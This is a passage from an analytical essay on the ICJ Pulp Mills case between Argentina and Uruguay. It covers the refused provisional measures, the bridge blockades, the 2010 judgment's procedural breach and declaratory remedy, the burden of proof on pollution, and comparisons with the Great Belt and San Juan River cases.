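As a fallback, Uruguay asked for an order telling Argentina not to make the dispute worse. Its lawyers argued that the Court could give such an order even without a threat of irreparable damage. The judges agreed that they had often ordered states not to aggravate a dispute, but noted that each of those orders had also contained some other measure (paragraph 49). They had already refused to order an end to the blockades, so they would not give this order on its own (paragraph 50).

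Judge Thomas Buergenthal of the United States voted for the refusal but thought this reasoning was wrong. In *Declaration of Judge Buergenthal* (2007), he argued that the Court has two separate powers under Article 41 of its Statute. One protects the rights in dispute and requires a danger of irreparable harm. The other protects the court case itself against coercion outside the courtroom, even if the coercion is unrelated to the subject of the dispute. He traced this second power to a 1939 order in which the Court's predecessor told Bulgaria not to aggravate a dispute with Belgium over an electricity company. In later cases the Court had said that it could prevent aggravation "whenever it considers that circumstances so require".

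His argument is stronger. Article 41 does not require the Court to combine the two kinds of measure, and the fact that it had always done so does not prove that it must. The majority had also accepted in paragraph 29 that it could protect Uruguay's right to have the Court decide the case, but the reasons that follow concern construction and do not explain why the blockades left that right unharmed. Argentina had argued that only an end to the proceedings could infringe a right to a judgment, but the judges did not say whether they agreed.

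Buergenthal's test would not have helped Uruguay, however. He asked whether the coercion was having "a serious adverse effect" on a state's ability to protect its rights in court. The blockades had cost Uruguay a lot of money, but its lawyers could still argue its case, so he too refused the request. His test seems too narrow for the problem he had identified. The protesters wanted to make Uruguay give up the mill whatever the Court decided, and a government can be under heavy pressure to do that even when its lawyers can argue freely.

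The Court has kept to the majority's view. Palchetti (2008), in *The power of the International Court of Justice to indicate provisional measures*, found that the Court had not treated a risk of aggravation as a reason to relax its other conditions. In 2019 the Court again rejected a request for non-aggravation measures, this time from the United Arab Emirates in a case brought by Qatar. Xue (2019), in *Declaration of Vice-President Xue*, disagreed with part of the reasoning but accepted the result because the Court had already ordered both states in 2018 not to aggravate the dispute.

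Argentina and Uruguay had no earlier order of that kind. In paragraph 53 the judges repeated their July call for both states to cooperate through CARU and avoid making the dispute harder to resolve. Koroma (2007), in *Declaration of Judge Koroma*, welcomed this because he thought part of a court's job was to encourage peaceful settlement and keep the situation from deteriorating. He also stressed that both states could still ask for protection later. But Bekker notes that the call was not binding, because it was not in the order's operative paragraph. Protesters had closed the bridge four months after the judges first made the call, so there was little reason to expect that repeating it would achieve more.

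Torres Bernárdez would have made the duty binding on both states. That could have worked against Uruguay, since Argentina might have argued that opening Orion before the judgment also aggravated the dispute.

### How the blockades ended

About a hundred protesters at the roadblock cheered when they heard the news from The Hague. More people joined them that day, and Estela Vence, one of the blockade's pioneers, told Montero and Lacunza that the turnout encouraged them to carry on. Another protester proposed building a shelter to use until Botnia left. José Luis Cancela, a Uruguayan foreign ministry official, pointed out that the Court had not declared the roadblocks lawful, but the protesters had expected to lose and took the refusal as a victory.

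The king of Spain had sent a diplomat to mediate between the two governments, but Uruguay would not negotiate until the roads were open, and Argentina still wanted the mill moved. The talks had failed by November 2007, when Orion started production. According to AS/COA's *Blocked Bridges Between Neighbors*, protesters then threatened larger blockades, and Uruguay itself closed all three bridges. It planned to reopen two of them and keep the one at Fray Bentos closed.

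The blockade outlasted the case, which ended with the final judgment in April 2010. The new presidents, Cristina Fernández of Argentina and José Mujica of Uruguay, then agreed to respect the judgment and to have scientists from both countries monitor the river. In June the Argentine government sued the blockade's leaders in a federal court, though it still refused to use force. Zibechi (2010), in *Environmental Resistance in the Uruguay River*, reports that the Gualeguaychú assembly voted by 402 to 315 on 16 June to lift the blockade for 60 days, and that traffic crossed again on 19 June. The protesters vowed to return if Fernández did not secure strict monitoring, according to an Associated Press report, Fox News' *Argentine activists end 4 year blockade of bridge to Uruguay*. By November, however, Zibechi described the blockade as over.

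By then it had lost much of its support. Jorge Bevacqua, who helped found a similar assembly in another river town, told Zibechi that it had shrunk to three or four people keeping guard in a building with a television and showers.

### The two refusals compared

The Court treated the two states alike. Each claimed a right under the 1975 Statute, and each lost because it could not show that irreparable harm to that right was likely before the judgment. Pointing to lost tourism did not help either state. The votes were also the same, and Bekker observes that the only dissenter each time was the judge chosen by the losing state. Torres Bernárdez, Uruguay's choice, voted against Argentina's request in 2006, and Vinuesa, Argentina's choice, voted against Uruguay's in 2007.

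The Court refused both countries' requests, but the refusals helped Uruguay more as time passed. Protesters can clear a road in an afternoon, and a blockade, unlike a half-built mill, leaves nothing on the ground. The refusals let the blockade continue, but they also let Botnia finish Orion, and the blockade did not stop it. Lescano's figure for a lost summer helps to explain why. It was far below the $350 million a year that Uruguay had expected from the two mills, so even with one of them gone, bearing the blockade's losses probably looked better than giving in.

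The refusals also left both sides free to rely on pressure. Uruguay could let construction continue, making the mill harder to undo each month, while the protesters could make it more expensive, and neither had much reason to stop first. The Mercosur arbitrators had authority over the roads but would not give an order about the future, and the Court would use its power to give binding orders only to protect rights under the river treaty, so neither ordered an end to the blockade.

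The Court could have done more in July 2006 with little downside. Argentina's request included an order against aggravating the dispute, and the Court could have granted that part and applied it to both states. This would have departed from its usual practice of combining such orders with other measures, but Botnia could have kept building, and Uruguay would have had a binding order to rely on when the protesters returned in November. The order might not have reopened the bridge, since Argentina would not use force even in 2010, when its president wanted the road clear, but it would at least have made it harder for the Argentine government to treat the blockade as a protest it could wait out.

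In its July order, the Court had warned Uruguay only about the risk of losing the case. But building also led to the blockade, which cost Uruguay money from the first summer, years before the case was decided, and would have cost it just as much if the judges had later found that it had done nothing wrong.

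## Whether Uruguay really bore the risk of building

On 8 November 2007 Uruguay gave Botnia permission to start the Orion mill, and production began the next day. Argentina had warned in its first full written pleading that it might add to its claims if the mill started before the judgment, but it never filed a second request for a halt. The mill was still running on 20 April 2010, when the judges ruled on the whole dispute.

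In July 2006 the Court warned that Uruguay bore all the risks of a ruling against it. The judges later found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. They also found, by eleven votes to three, that it had not broken its duties to protect the river, and they unanimously rejected everything else the two states had asked for. Despite the Court's warning, Uruguay did not have to pay anything, alter the mill or take it down.

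### How Uruguay broke the procedure

The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay should have informed CARU about each mill before authorizing it. CARU had received only a public summary for the CMB mill, and nothing from Uruguay for Orion. Uruguay argued that the companies had told CARU about their plans, but the judges said the duty to inform CARU belonged to the state.

Uruguay should also have sent Argentina the full environmental assessments, through CARU, before deciding whether the mills were acceptable. Argentina received the documents on the CMB mill a few weeks after Uruguay authorized it, and the Orion documents started to arrive about six months after that mill's authorization. The judges did not accept Uruguay's compliance with its own environmental law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

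The last breach was building during the talks. Uruguay conceded that a state must not carry out a project while negotiating about it, but argued that preparatory work such as laying foundations was allowed. The judges answered that the foundations were part of the construction.

Uruguay had two further defences. It said the foreign ministers' understanding of March 2004 had replaced the treaty procedure. The judges accepted that such an agreement could replace it, but only if Uruguay supplied the information it had promised, which it never did. Uruguay also argued that Argentina had accepted the mills in 2005, because the press release setting up the joint technical group mentioned plants "that are being constructed". The judges read those words only as a statement of fact.

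Following the procedure might have delayed construction only slightly. Botnia applied for its authorization on 31 March 2004. If Uruguay had given CARU a complete file that day, the treaty's 390 days would have run out in late April 2005, about two weeks after Uruguay let Botnia start clearing the site and four months before it allowed the foundations. The procedure would probably have taken longer in practice, since Botnia's assessment needed revision and Argentina could have asked for more documents. Still, Uruguay may have saved only a few months by not following the procedure, and that breach was the only claim Argentina won.

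### Why Uruguay could build once the talks had failed

The judges agreed with Argentina that a state may neither build nor authorize building while the treaty procedure is under way, because negotiations would otherwise have no purpose. But they rejected Argentina's argument that this no-construction obligation lasted until the Court had ruled.

They gave several reasons. Article 9 of the 1975 Statute bars construction only during the procedure in Articles 7 to 12, and no other provision extends the ban. The duty to negotiate does not oblige the states to agree. Article 12 lets either state go to the Court but does not require it, so on Argentina's reading a ban could last forever if neither sued. The Court can settle disputes about the treaty's meaning, but the treaty does not give it the final decision on whether a factory may go ahead.

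Under the judgment, a state may build "at its own risk" once the negotiating period is over (paragraph 154). Both governments had declared the talks a failure by 3 February 2006, so the judges held that Uruguay's wrongful conduct ended that day, three months before Argentina brought its case.

Several judges disagreed with the majority about Article 12, as do Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017) in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*. The paper points out that Article 60 already let either state sue, so Article 12 adds little unless it gives the Court a special role in the procedure. On that view, which the dissenting judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma share, Uruguay had to wait for the judgment. This reading is reasonable, but the majority's is better, because a cross-reference between two articles is a weak basis for inferring a ban that could hold up a neighbour's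 project for four years.

The date of 3 February 2006 is harder to defend. The judges treated the joint technical group's 180 days as the negotiating period under Article 12, although Uruguay had skipped the earlier steps and was pouring concrete while the group met. So a state that notifies nobody, builds during the talks and waits for them to fail ends up as free to build as one that followed every step. The judges could have avoided this by holding that the negotiating period begins only once notification is complete.

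### Why Argentina received only a declaration

Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill and to pay for any damage that dismantling would not repair. International law generally favours restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. It makes exceptions where restoration is physically impossible, or where the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restoration over compensation.

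Argentina said that Uruguay could not rely on the second exception. Uruguay had told the Court in 2006 that it alone would decide whether to build and so risk having to dismantle the mills, and it had known since May of that year that Argentina wanted the site restored. Argentina therefore wanted the judges to assess the burden as it stood when the case began, while Uruguay wanted them to use the date of the judgment, when one mill was already finished. Uruguay also argued that demolition would eliminate too many jobs and too much revenue, although its lawyer had said in June 2006 that it would have to accept such an order.

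Much of the value of a builder's promise to bear the risk depends on this choice of date. If judges assess the burden at the end, every dollar the builder spends makes demolition look less proportionate, so the builder can reduce its legal risk by building faster. Assessing the burden at the start removes that incentive. I think Argentina had the better argument, at least against a state that had asked to take the risk, but the Court decided the case without choosing a date.

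It reasoned instead that a remedy must fit the injury and the nature of the breach (paragraph 274). Uruguay had been free to build after February 2006, and the judges had found no breach of its duties to protect the river. Dismantling the mill was therefore not an appropriate remedy for procedural breaches (paragraph 275). For the same reasons, the judges refused compensation for Argentina's alleged losses in tourism and agriculture. They also declined to make Uruguay guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future, because courts presume that states act in good faith.

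The only remaining remedy was satisfaction, which consists of acknowledging the breach. The Court held that its own declaration of the breach was enough, as Uruguay had proposed in its last written pleading in case it lost on procedure.

No judge voted for demolition. Even Vinuesa, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who thought Uruguay had also broken its duties to protect the river, joined the unanimous vote against Argentina's remaining requests. A single vote covered all of those requests, so it does not show each judge's reasons.

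In 2006 the majority was not convinced that a breach of procedure would be impossible to remedy later. The eventual remedy was a declaration that Argentina had been right about the consultation, so Argentina's prediction that its procedural rights would become purely theoretical was nearly correct.

The judges' reasoning in 2010 was also awkwardly circular. They explained why Uruguay did not have to wait by recalling their earlier statement that construction could not create a fait accompli, and by describing the Court as the "ultimate guarantor" of the treaty. They then refused to order dismantling partly because Uruguay had not been obliged to wait. These positions are consistent, since the Court could still have ordered the mill's removal if it had polluted the river unlawfully. But a state whose only complaint was the missed consultation could not get construction halted or the mill removed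 afterwards.

### Whether the remedy was empty

Maljean-Dubois and Richard blame this result on what they call an artificial separation between procedural and substantive obligations. Roughly, the Court treated duties that applied before the mill opened as procedural and those that applied afterwards as substantive. They show that this does not work well, because an environmental impact assessment is a procedural step that must come before a mill opens, yet the judges dealt with it mainly under the duty to prevent pollution. The judges also classed the duty to coordinate through CARU to protect the river's ecological balance as substantive, though coordination is procedural too.

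The classification determined the remedy. The judges treated a procedural breach as already over, so Uruguay had nothing left to stop. Duties to protect the river, however, continue for as long as the mill runs. According to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, if Uruguay had breached one of those duties, the Court would have had to order the mill shut down until there was new data or cleaner technology.

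Their main objection is that neighbouring states prevent environmental harm by consulting each other. The duties to inform and notify are more precise than the vague duty to prevent pollution, so a state can more easily prove that they were breached. If Uruguay had consulted Argentina in time, it might have chosen another site or design. The Court accepted that the two kinds of duty had a "functional link", but did not let it affect the remedy. They also suspect that the judges first decided to leave a huge investment alone and then looked for reasons, which spared the Court embarrassment over its 2006 refusal to halt the mills.

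The suspicion is impossible to test, and Argentina had itself relied on the distinction between procedure and substance. The best reply to the rest of the criticism is that demolishing the mill would have been out of proportion, because Argentina had not shown that it polluted the river. Uruguay would have lost a working factory with no demonstrable benefit to the river. If Uruguay had followed the procedure and the talks had failed, it could lawfully have built the same mill in the same place. Without the consultation, Argentina lost a chance to change the project, but that chance was worth much less than the mill.

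This reply is convincing about demolition, but it does not show that a declaration was enough. The judges could have ordered the two states to hold the missing consultation about changes that were still practical, such as extra effluent treatment. They could also have awarded modest compensation for the lost chance, though this would have been difficult without evidence of what Argentina would have achieved. Argentina weakened its case by concentrating on dismantling the mill and on losses in tourism and agriculture, since both claims depended heavily on proof of pollution.

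The declaration had some political value. In July 2010 the two presidents agreed to have two scientists from each country assess the mill's effects, and Maljean-Dubois and Richard think this gave Argentina the say it had wanted from the beginning. But the declaration was a weak deterrent, and the judges' presumption of good faith seems a little generous in hindsight. Maljean-Dubois and Richard report that in 2013 Uruguay decided on its own to raise the mill's output considerably, and that Argentina threatened to go back to the Court.

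### Denmark's bridge over the Great Belt

The warning that Uruguay might have to dismantle its mills came from an earlier dispute over a Danish bridge, in which Denmark ended up paying something. The International Court of Justice's *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991) order describes a road bridge 65 metres above the water, across the main channel between the Baltic and the North Sea. A Finnish shipyard built drill ships and oil rigs, some about 150 metres tall. Finland claimed that these had a right to pass, and asked the judges to stop the construction that would block them.

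The judges unanimously refused Finland's request to halt the bridge, relying on Denmark's assurance that the channel would stay open until the end of 1994. Finland had also argued that each finished part of the project made the rest harder to change, and that the bids for building the bridge would expire within weeks. These arguments failed, as did Argentina's similar later argument about foundations.

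Denmark tried to limit its risk. Its lawyers said that even if Finland won, removing or altering the bridge would be an excessive burden, so Finland could receive only money. The Court did not accept this, and answered with the warning about dismantling that it later quoted to Uruguay (paragraph 31). It added that nothing a state does during a case can improve its legal position, and left Denmark to decide whether to delay or change the bridge in light of Finland's claim (paragraph 33). Denmark had also asked that Finland cover its losses if the Court ordered a halt and Finland then lost the case, but the Court ordered no halt, so it did not have to consider this.

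The two prime ministers settled the dispute by telephone on 3 September 1992, eleven days before the hearings on the merits. Under the terms given in *Uluslararası Adalet Divanı’nın Büyük Kemer Geçidine İlişkin Dava ile İlgili Kararının Analizi* (Koskenniemi, 2012), a Turkish translation of an earlier article, Denmark paid 90 million kroner, then about $15 million, and Finland dropped the case. Finland called the money compensation, but Denmark insisted that it was offered to reach a friendly settlement and was not payment for breaching any Finnish right. The International Court of Justice (1992) recorded Finland's withdrawal in an order a week after the settlement. The bridge opened in 1998 at its planned height.

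Martti Koskenniemi had been one of Finland's representatives in the case, so his explanation of why Denmark paid is informed but not neutral. He thinks Denmark wanted to keep building without worrying about the final judgment, and that the judges' remark about dismantling must have made it uneasy. Denmark was also not fully confident in its argument that oil rigs have no right of passage. The payment was also low, at between 6 and 9 per cent of the estimated cost of an opening section in the bridge, which Finland put at perhaps $250 million and Denmark at up to a billion kroner.

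The negotiators based the payment on the likely harm to Finland, so that percentage isn't the chance that Denmark would lose. Many rigs could take a shallower route through the Sound, between Denmark and Sweden, if the shipyard modified them for $1 million to $4 million each. At that price, $15 million would have covered between four and fifteen rigs. Finland also had reasons to settle, as the shipyard's interest in the channel was shrinking and the judges might have made Finland share the cost of changing the bridge.

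Denmark's risk was more serious than Uruguay's in two ways. The hearings were due to start more than two years before the bridge could block the channel, so the judges could have ordered a change while the work was unfinished. Denmark also admitted that the bridge would stop any vessel taller than 65 metres, so if Finland had proved its right of passage, it would not have needed a long scientific argument to show that the bridge interfered with that right. In Uruguay's case, the Orion mill had been running for almost two and a half years when the Court ruled, and its effects on the river were still in dispute.

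### The two cases about the San Juan River

Costa Rica and Nicaragua sued each other over the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border. Nicaragua sued in December 2011 over a road that Costa Rica was building beside the river, according to the International Court of Justice's summary *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2013). In December 2013, the judges refused to halt the work, even though the rights Nicaragua claimed appeared plausible, as the American Society of International Law noted at the time.

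The final judgment came two years later and resembled the one on the pulp mills. The judges found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's environmental impact before building it. But Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm to the river, so the court declared the breach without awarding Nicaragua any money, and Costa Rica kept the road.

The other case was about a channel that Nicaragua had dug through a disputed wetland. Costa Rica could not prove that Nicaragua's dredging of the river had harmed its wetland, and the International Court of Justice found that the dredging breached none of Nicaragua's substantive duties. But the judges held that the disputed land belonged to Costa Rica, which made digging the channel unlawful. They also found that Nicaragua had breached the Court's 2011 provisional measures by digging two more channels and stationing troops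 in the area in 2013.

Nicaragua therefore had to pay. In February 2018 the Court fixed the sum at $378,890.59, made up as follows:

- $120,000 for the damage to the wetland and the loss of what it provided, such as timber and clean air;
- $2,708.39 for restoring the wetland;
- $236,032.16 for Costa Rica's expenses in dealing with Nicaragua's activities;
- $20,150.04 in interest on those expenses.

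Less than a third of the money was for damage to the environment. Costa Rica had asked for about $2.8 million for the first item alone and received about 4 per cent of that. The Court had never before awarded compensation for environmental damage, and the amount would hardly deter a government from a project worth hundreds of millions.

Nicaragua was not a typical case of a state building at its own risk, because it was digging on another state's land and later defied a Court order. The award is still evidence of what the Court may give when a claimant has proved both a breach and some damage.

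| Project | Outcome | What the builder paid | What happened to the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's bridge | Settlement, 1992 | About $15 million | Denmark built the bridge as planned |
| Uruguay's Orion mill | Breach of procedure, 2010 | Nothing | The mill kept running |
| Costa Rica's road | Breach of the duty to assess, 2015 | Nothing | The road stayed |
| Nicaragua's channels | Breach of sovereignty, 2015; award, 2018 | About $379,000 | Nicaragua had to fill in one trench |

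In November 2013, while the case was still going on, the judges ordered Nicaragua to fill the trench, which was on a beach and cheap to fill. No state had to remove a bridge, a road or a factory in any of the four cases, but four cases are too few to support a firm rule.

### Why ENCE left the river

ENCE was the only builder in the dispute to move its project. The International Court of Justice recorded the company's September 2006 announcement without giving a reason, so the Court's account doesn't show whether ENCE left because of the lawsuit, the protests or its own business plans.

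Legal risk alone probably doesn't explain why ENCE left Fray Bentos. The Court had refused Argentina's request ten weeks earlier, so ENCE's legal position was better in September than in June. The company also kept the project in Uruguay, moving it to Punta Pereyra, which suggests that its problem was with Fray Bentos and not the country. The first round of road blockades had ended in May, but ENCE had good reason to expect more. That may be why it moved, though this is only a guess.

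ENCE had only cleared ground, so it had much less to lose by leaving than Botnia, which was already building a mill. This supports Argentina's complaint that consultation is most useful before the foundations are laid. A neighbour with a good argument for another site has a much better chance of persuading a company that has not started building than one that has.

The Court later found that Uruguay had also broken the treaty over the CMB mill, which was never built, so no declaration could have changed anything at the site.

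### What the risk covered

The Court told Uruguay in 2006 that it could order the removal of the Orion mill, and it still had that power at the merits stage. Uruguay argued then that the 1975 Statute provides only for compensation when a state pollutes the river. The Court replied that those provisions do not rule out other remedies for breaches of procedure (paragraph 272).

The Court was never very likely to order demolition, though. Given the judgment, it is hard to imagine the Court ordering it for a failure to consult alone. Argentina would have had to prove unlawful pollution too, and even then the judges might have preferred a lesser remedy. Uruguay had suggested in its last pleading that the Court could order additional protective measures if the mill fell short of the treaty's requirements. To keep the remedy proportionate, the Court would probably have required better filters or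 lower output before it ordered demolition.

Botnia's parent company sold its interest in the mill to UPM, another Finnish company, in December 2009, after the final hearings and four months before the judgment. A buyer that expected demolition would presumably have waited. The sale suggests that people with money at stake did not take paragraph 78 to mean that the mill might soon be gone, though this is weak evidence because the price or terms may have allowed for the risk.

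If the mill had poisoned the fish and Argentina had proved it, Uruguay would have owed compensation to the Argentine government. The fishermen could not bring a case in the Court themselves, so they would have depended on their government to pass the money on.

Some losses were outside the arrangement. Argentina complained that smells from the mill spoiled the river for holidaymakers at Gualeguaychú, and that the mill was noisy and ugly. The judges held that the treaty did not cover smells, noise or views, so they had no jurisdiction over these complaints. A guest house owner who lost customers because of the smell could not have recovered anything through this case, even with perfect evidence.

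Denmark's settlement had a similar gap. Other countries on the Baltic also used the Great Belt, and Koskenniemi notes that an agreement between Denmark and Finland could not by itself take away their rights. Russia raised concerns at the United Nations that December, but Denmark paid only Finland, the only country that had sued.

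## Who must prove harm, and what the river monitoring found

Uruguay kept its mill in 2010 mainly because Argentina could not prove that the mill had harmed the river. The mill, Orion, had been running for more than two years, and both governments had given the judges many measurements of the water. They disagreed about what many of these meant, so the result depended partly on which side had to prove its case.

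### Precaution and the burden of proof

Argentina wanted Uruguay to bear, or at least share, the burden of proving that the mill was safe. The International Court of Justice rejected both ideas, holding that a state that asserts a fact must prove it, whether it is the claimant or the defendant (paragraph 162). The judges accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the 1975 Statute, but held that it does not reverse the burden of proof (paragraph 164). They did not say what else the approach might change, and they did not use it when assessing the individual pollutants.

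The judges did expect Uruguay to supply evidence that only it held (paragraph 163). Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts about the effluent. The judges replied that Argentina had collected plenty of data itself and could read Uruguay's reports. That answer is fair for the river, which both states could sample, but weaker for the effluent inside the mill, where the figures came from Botnia, DINAMA and consultants working for the IFC.

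Argentina also had to prove that a chemical in the water was harmful, not just present, because the treaty defines pollution as introducing substances that have harmful effects. The judges measured harm against the treaty, CARU's standards and each country's own regulations. The duty to prevent pollution requires due diligence, which means a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with reasonable vigilance, but does not have to guarantee a clean river.

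The judges never settled how strong the evidence had to be. In different places they looked for "clear", "convincing" or "sufficient" evidence, and they concluded that there was no "conclusive evidence" of harm or of a lack of diligence (paragraph 265). In 2006 the majority had asked only for evidence suggesting irreparable damage. Courts normally ask for more before a final ruling, but the finding in Uruguay's favour means only that Argentina failed to prove harm. It does not establish that there was none.

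On 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened, its effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of AOX, a measure of chlorinated organic compounds, above the limit of 6. The judges found no breach because nobody had shown that this was more than an isolated episode. If Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, it would have had to show that the episode was isolated. It could probably have done so, since the monitoring reports recorded only a few such readings.

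### Phosphorus and the algal bloom of February 2009

Phosphorus feeds algae, and too much can cause blooms, some of them toxic. The River Uruguay already contained a lot of it before the Orion mill opened. In February 2005 DINAMA warned that blooms were becoming more frequent and intense, and estimated that the mill would add 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly what a city of 65,000 people would release in untreated sewage. It accepted the discharge on condition that Botnia compensated for any increase in pollutants already at critical levels. In April 2008 Botnia reached an agreement with the state water company, OSE, on treating the town sewage of Fray Bentos.

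The figures before the judges were these:

| Phosphorus | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reaching the river each year from all sources | About 19,000 tonnes |
| Discharged by the mill in 2008 | About 15 tonnes |
| Average concentration in the mill's effluent in 2008 | 0.59 mg per litre |
| Uruguay's limit for effluent | 5 mg per litre |
| Uruguay's standard for river water | 0.025 mg per litre |

The mill's share of the total was therefore about 0.08 per cent. Argentina did not dispute the tonnages. CARU had no phosphorus standard, so the judges applied Uruguay's. Phosphorus in the river exceeded the standard for water, but it had been high before the mill started. The judges called the mill's contribution insignificant, took account of the compensation measures and found no breach (paragraph 247).

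The dilution of the effluent is a better measure than its share of the yearly total, because algae bloom in particular places, on warm days, when the water is slow or flowing backwards. Uruguay expected any effluent that drifted upstream to the Esteros de Farrapos wetland to be diluted a thousandfold by the time it arrived. At that dilution, effluent with 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre would add about 0.0006 milligrams per litre, or 2 per cent of the standard for river water. If still water near the outlet diluted it only a hundredfold, an assumption for illustration, it would add almost a quarter of the standard. The actual dilution depends on how the river flows. The two sides had used different models of the flow, and the judges saw "no need" to examine them in detail (paragraph 213).

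Excusing a source because it is small also ignores how small sources add up. A thousand mills like Orion would supply about four-fifths of the river's present phosphorus, and each owner could say that their mill's share was insignificant. DINAMA's condition was better because it was meant to stop the total from rising. Argentina wanted a third stage of effluent treatment, which would have removed more phosphorus at the mill. Uruguay agreed that this was feasible but said it would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge.

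On 4 February 2009 a bloom of blue-green algae appeared on the river. Argentina blamed the mill, citing effluent products in the algae and satellite images of chlorophyll in the water. Uruguay said the bloom could have started far upstream, and that the most likely cause was extra sewage from Gualeguaychú, which was full of visitors for its yearly carnival. Both sides agreed that nutrient levels had been high before and after the bloom, that heat and slow or reversed flow help algae grow, and that the bloom soon disappeared.

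The judges held that Argentina had not established that the mill's nutrients caused the bloom (paragraph 250). The burden of proof probably mattered more here than anywhere else in the judgment. Uruguay's explanations were plausible but unproven, and it might well have lost the point if it had had to prove that the mill was not responsible. Even then, a bloom that soon disappeared would have been poor evidence of irreparable damage.

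### Whether the judges needed their own experts

Three judges voted against the finding that Uruguay had met its duties to protect the river: Vinuesa, Al-Khasawneh and Simma. Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, thought that the Court had handled the science so badly that they could not tell whether the mill had polluted the river.

They objected in part to scientists appearing as counsel. Both governments had put experts on their legal teams, so the experts addressed the judges as advocates and the other side could not question them as witnesses. The majority agreed this was unsatisfactory and said such people should testify as experts or witnesses in future (paragraph 167). Al-Khasawneh and Simma replied that the Court need not have been so passive, since its rules let it ask the parties to produce experts for questioning.

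Neil McCubbin's case suggests why questioning would have been useful. In 2006 he was one of the two Canadians who reviewed the draft study of the mills for the IFC and found many gaps in it. The judgment lists him among Uruguay's scientific advisers and experts. Uruguay also urged the judges to treat the IFC's consultants as independent and give their work "special weight". McCubbin's later role does not discredit his review, which was hard on both companies, but Argentina had good reason to want to ask him about it.

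The dissenters wanted the Court to appoint its own experts, which Article 50 of its Statute allows at any time. It had done so in 1948, when three naval experts studied whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. World Trade Organization panels usually appoint three to six experts, who answer questions in writing and then discuss their answers with both sides at a meeting.

Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, wrote that it had "not infrequently" taken advice from mapmakers, hydrographers and others without telling the parties. Al-Khasawneh and Simma call these people "experts fantômes" (phantom experts) and consider using them unacceptable in a case that depends on science, because neither side can challenge advice it never sees. They do not allege that the Court used any in this case.

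Judge Yusuf voted with the majority, but he also thought the judges were too reluctant to seek outside help. He wrote in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* that an expert report would have made the process more transparent and given both governments more confidence in the technical findings.

The argument is strongest for nonylphenols, chemicals that come from certain detergents. Argentina said it had found the highest levels in the water in front of the mill and just downstream, and that levels in the sediment there had risen rapidly between September 2006 and February 2009. Uruguay answered with sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used such detergents. The judges found no clear evidence linking the nonylphenols to the mill. An expert with access to the mill could have tested its effluent and checked its purchasing records, which would have been much more informative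 than weighing Argentina's samples against the officials' denials.

The judges handled other points well enough without an expert. Argentina claimed at the hearings that dissolved oxygen had fallen below CARU's minimum. Uruguay replied that Argentina had misread a Spanish term and that the figures measured the water's demand for oxygen instead. The judges checked several sets of data, including an Argentine report that described oxygen levels as normal, and rejected the claim. Nobody disputed the phosphorus tonnages, so an expert would have added little there either.

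Experts also cannot eliminate the burden of proof. If they had reported that nobody could tell what caused the bloom, one state would still have had to lose the point. But they could have left the Court fewer questions to decide by burden of proof, and Al-Khasawneh and Simma are right that the Court gave up this chance too easily. A speech from the ICJ (2018) later accepted that judges may need their own experts even when both sides bring some.

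The two dissenters also argued, more ambitiously, that Article 12 of the 1975 Statute gave the Court a role in assessing a project's risks before construction, instead of looking for damage afterwards. They left aside whether the builder had to wait in the meantime. Early assessment would suit harm that builds up slowly, which may be hard to detect after two years of operation. But it would also make the Court something like a planning authority for the river, and a cross-reference is a weak basis for that role.

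### The duty to assess harm across a border

In the judgment's most influential passage, the judges held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment wherever a proposed industrial activity could do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource (paragraph 204). A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. States must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead and monitor the effects once operations begin, for the life of the project if necessary.

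The duty to assess a project's environmental impact gives a neighbour some of what Argentina had sought through the burden of proof, because the builder's government has to investigate possible harm before anyone has proved a danger exists. But the judges left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, provided that the assessment suits the size and likely effects of the project. The main treaty with detailed requirements, the 1991 Espoo Convention, did not bind either country. Even so, a court may still find that a government did not take the assessment seriously.

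The judges applied the duty leniently to Uruguay. Argentina said that nobody had properly considered other sites. The IFC's final study showed that Botnia had looked at four in 2003. The company rejected La Paloma because it had little fresh water and was important for birds, Nueva Palmira because it was near homes and places of recreation and cultural value, and Paso de los Toros because the river ran too low in the dry season. Uruguay could therefore have easily answered Argentina's question in August 2005, when it declined to explain its "sovereign decision".

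The judges also found that the documents Argentina relied on imposed no legal duty to consult nearby residents, but held that Uruguay had consulted them anyway. Residents of both countries attended a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004, eight weeks before Uruguay authorized Orion, and people submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns.

### What the joint monitoring found

The judgment obliged Uruguay to keep monitoring the mill, and both states to let CARU do its own monitoring (paragraph 266). Under a July 2010 agreement between the two presidents, a scientific committee with members from each country took on the monitoring. Notife's *El Comité Científico tomará nuevas muestras en la pastera Botnia-UPM* describes the committee's first visits, a look around in October 2010 and a rehearsal in May 2011. The committee then began taking samples and sending them to laboratories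 in Canada.

The public waited more than five years for the results. According to CARU (2016), the committee handed over the first set of results that the two countries would publish together on 26 October 2016. It covered 50 rounds of sampling at the mill and at the mouth of the River Gualeguaychú, from June 2011 to July 2015, and 32 rounds on a stretch of the River Uruguay, from September 2012 to April 2015.

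Some newspapers took the results as proof against the mill. El Cronista's *Botnia un informe confirma contaminación en los ríos Uruguay y Gualeguaychú* announced that a report had confirmed contamination. But the many substances it listed as above the limit, from aluminium to nickel, were found at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú. That river flows into the Uruguay from the Argentine side, so the list was not evidence about the mill's effluent.

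The most recent figures for the mill are in CARU's *Informe de incumplimientos normativos reportados en el monitoreo de los efluentes* (2025), which lists every breach of the effluent limits that the committee recorded on 122 visits between June 2011 and December 2021. There were twelve:

| Measurement | Limit | Readings outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oils and greases | 50 mg per litre | 197 in 2014; 77 and 57 in 2020 |
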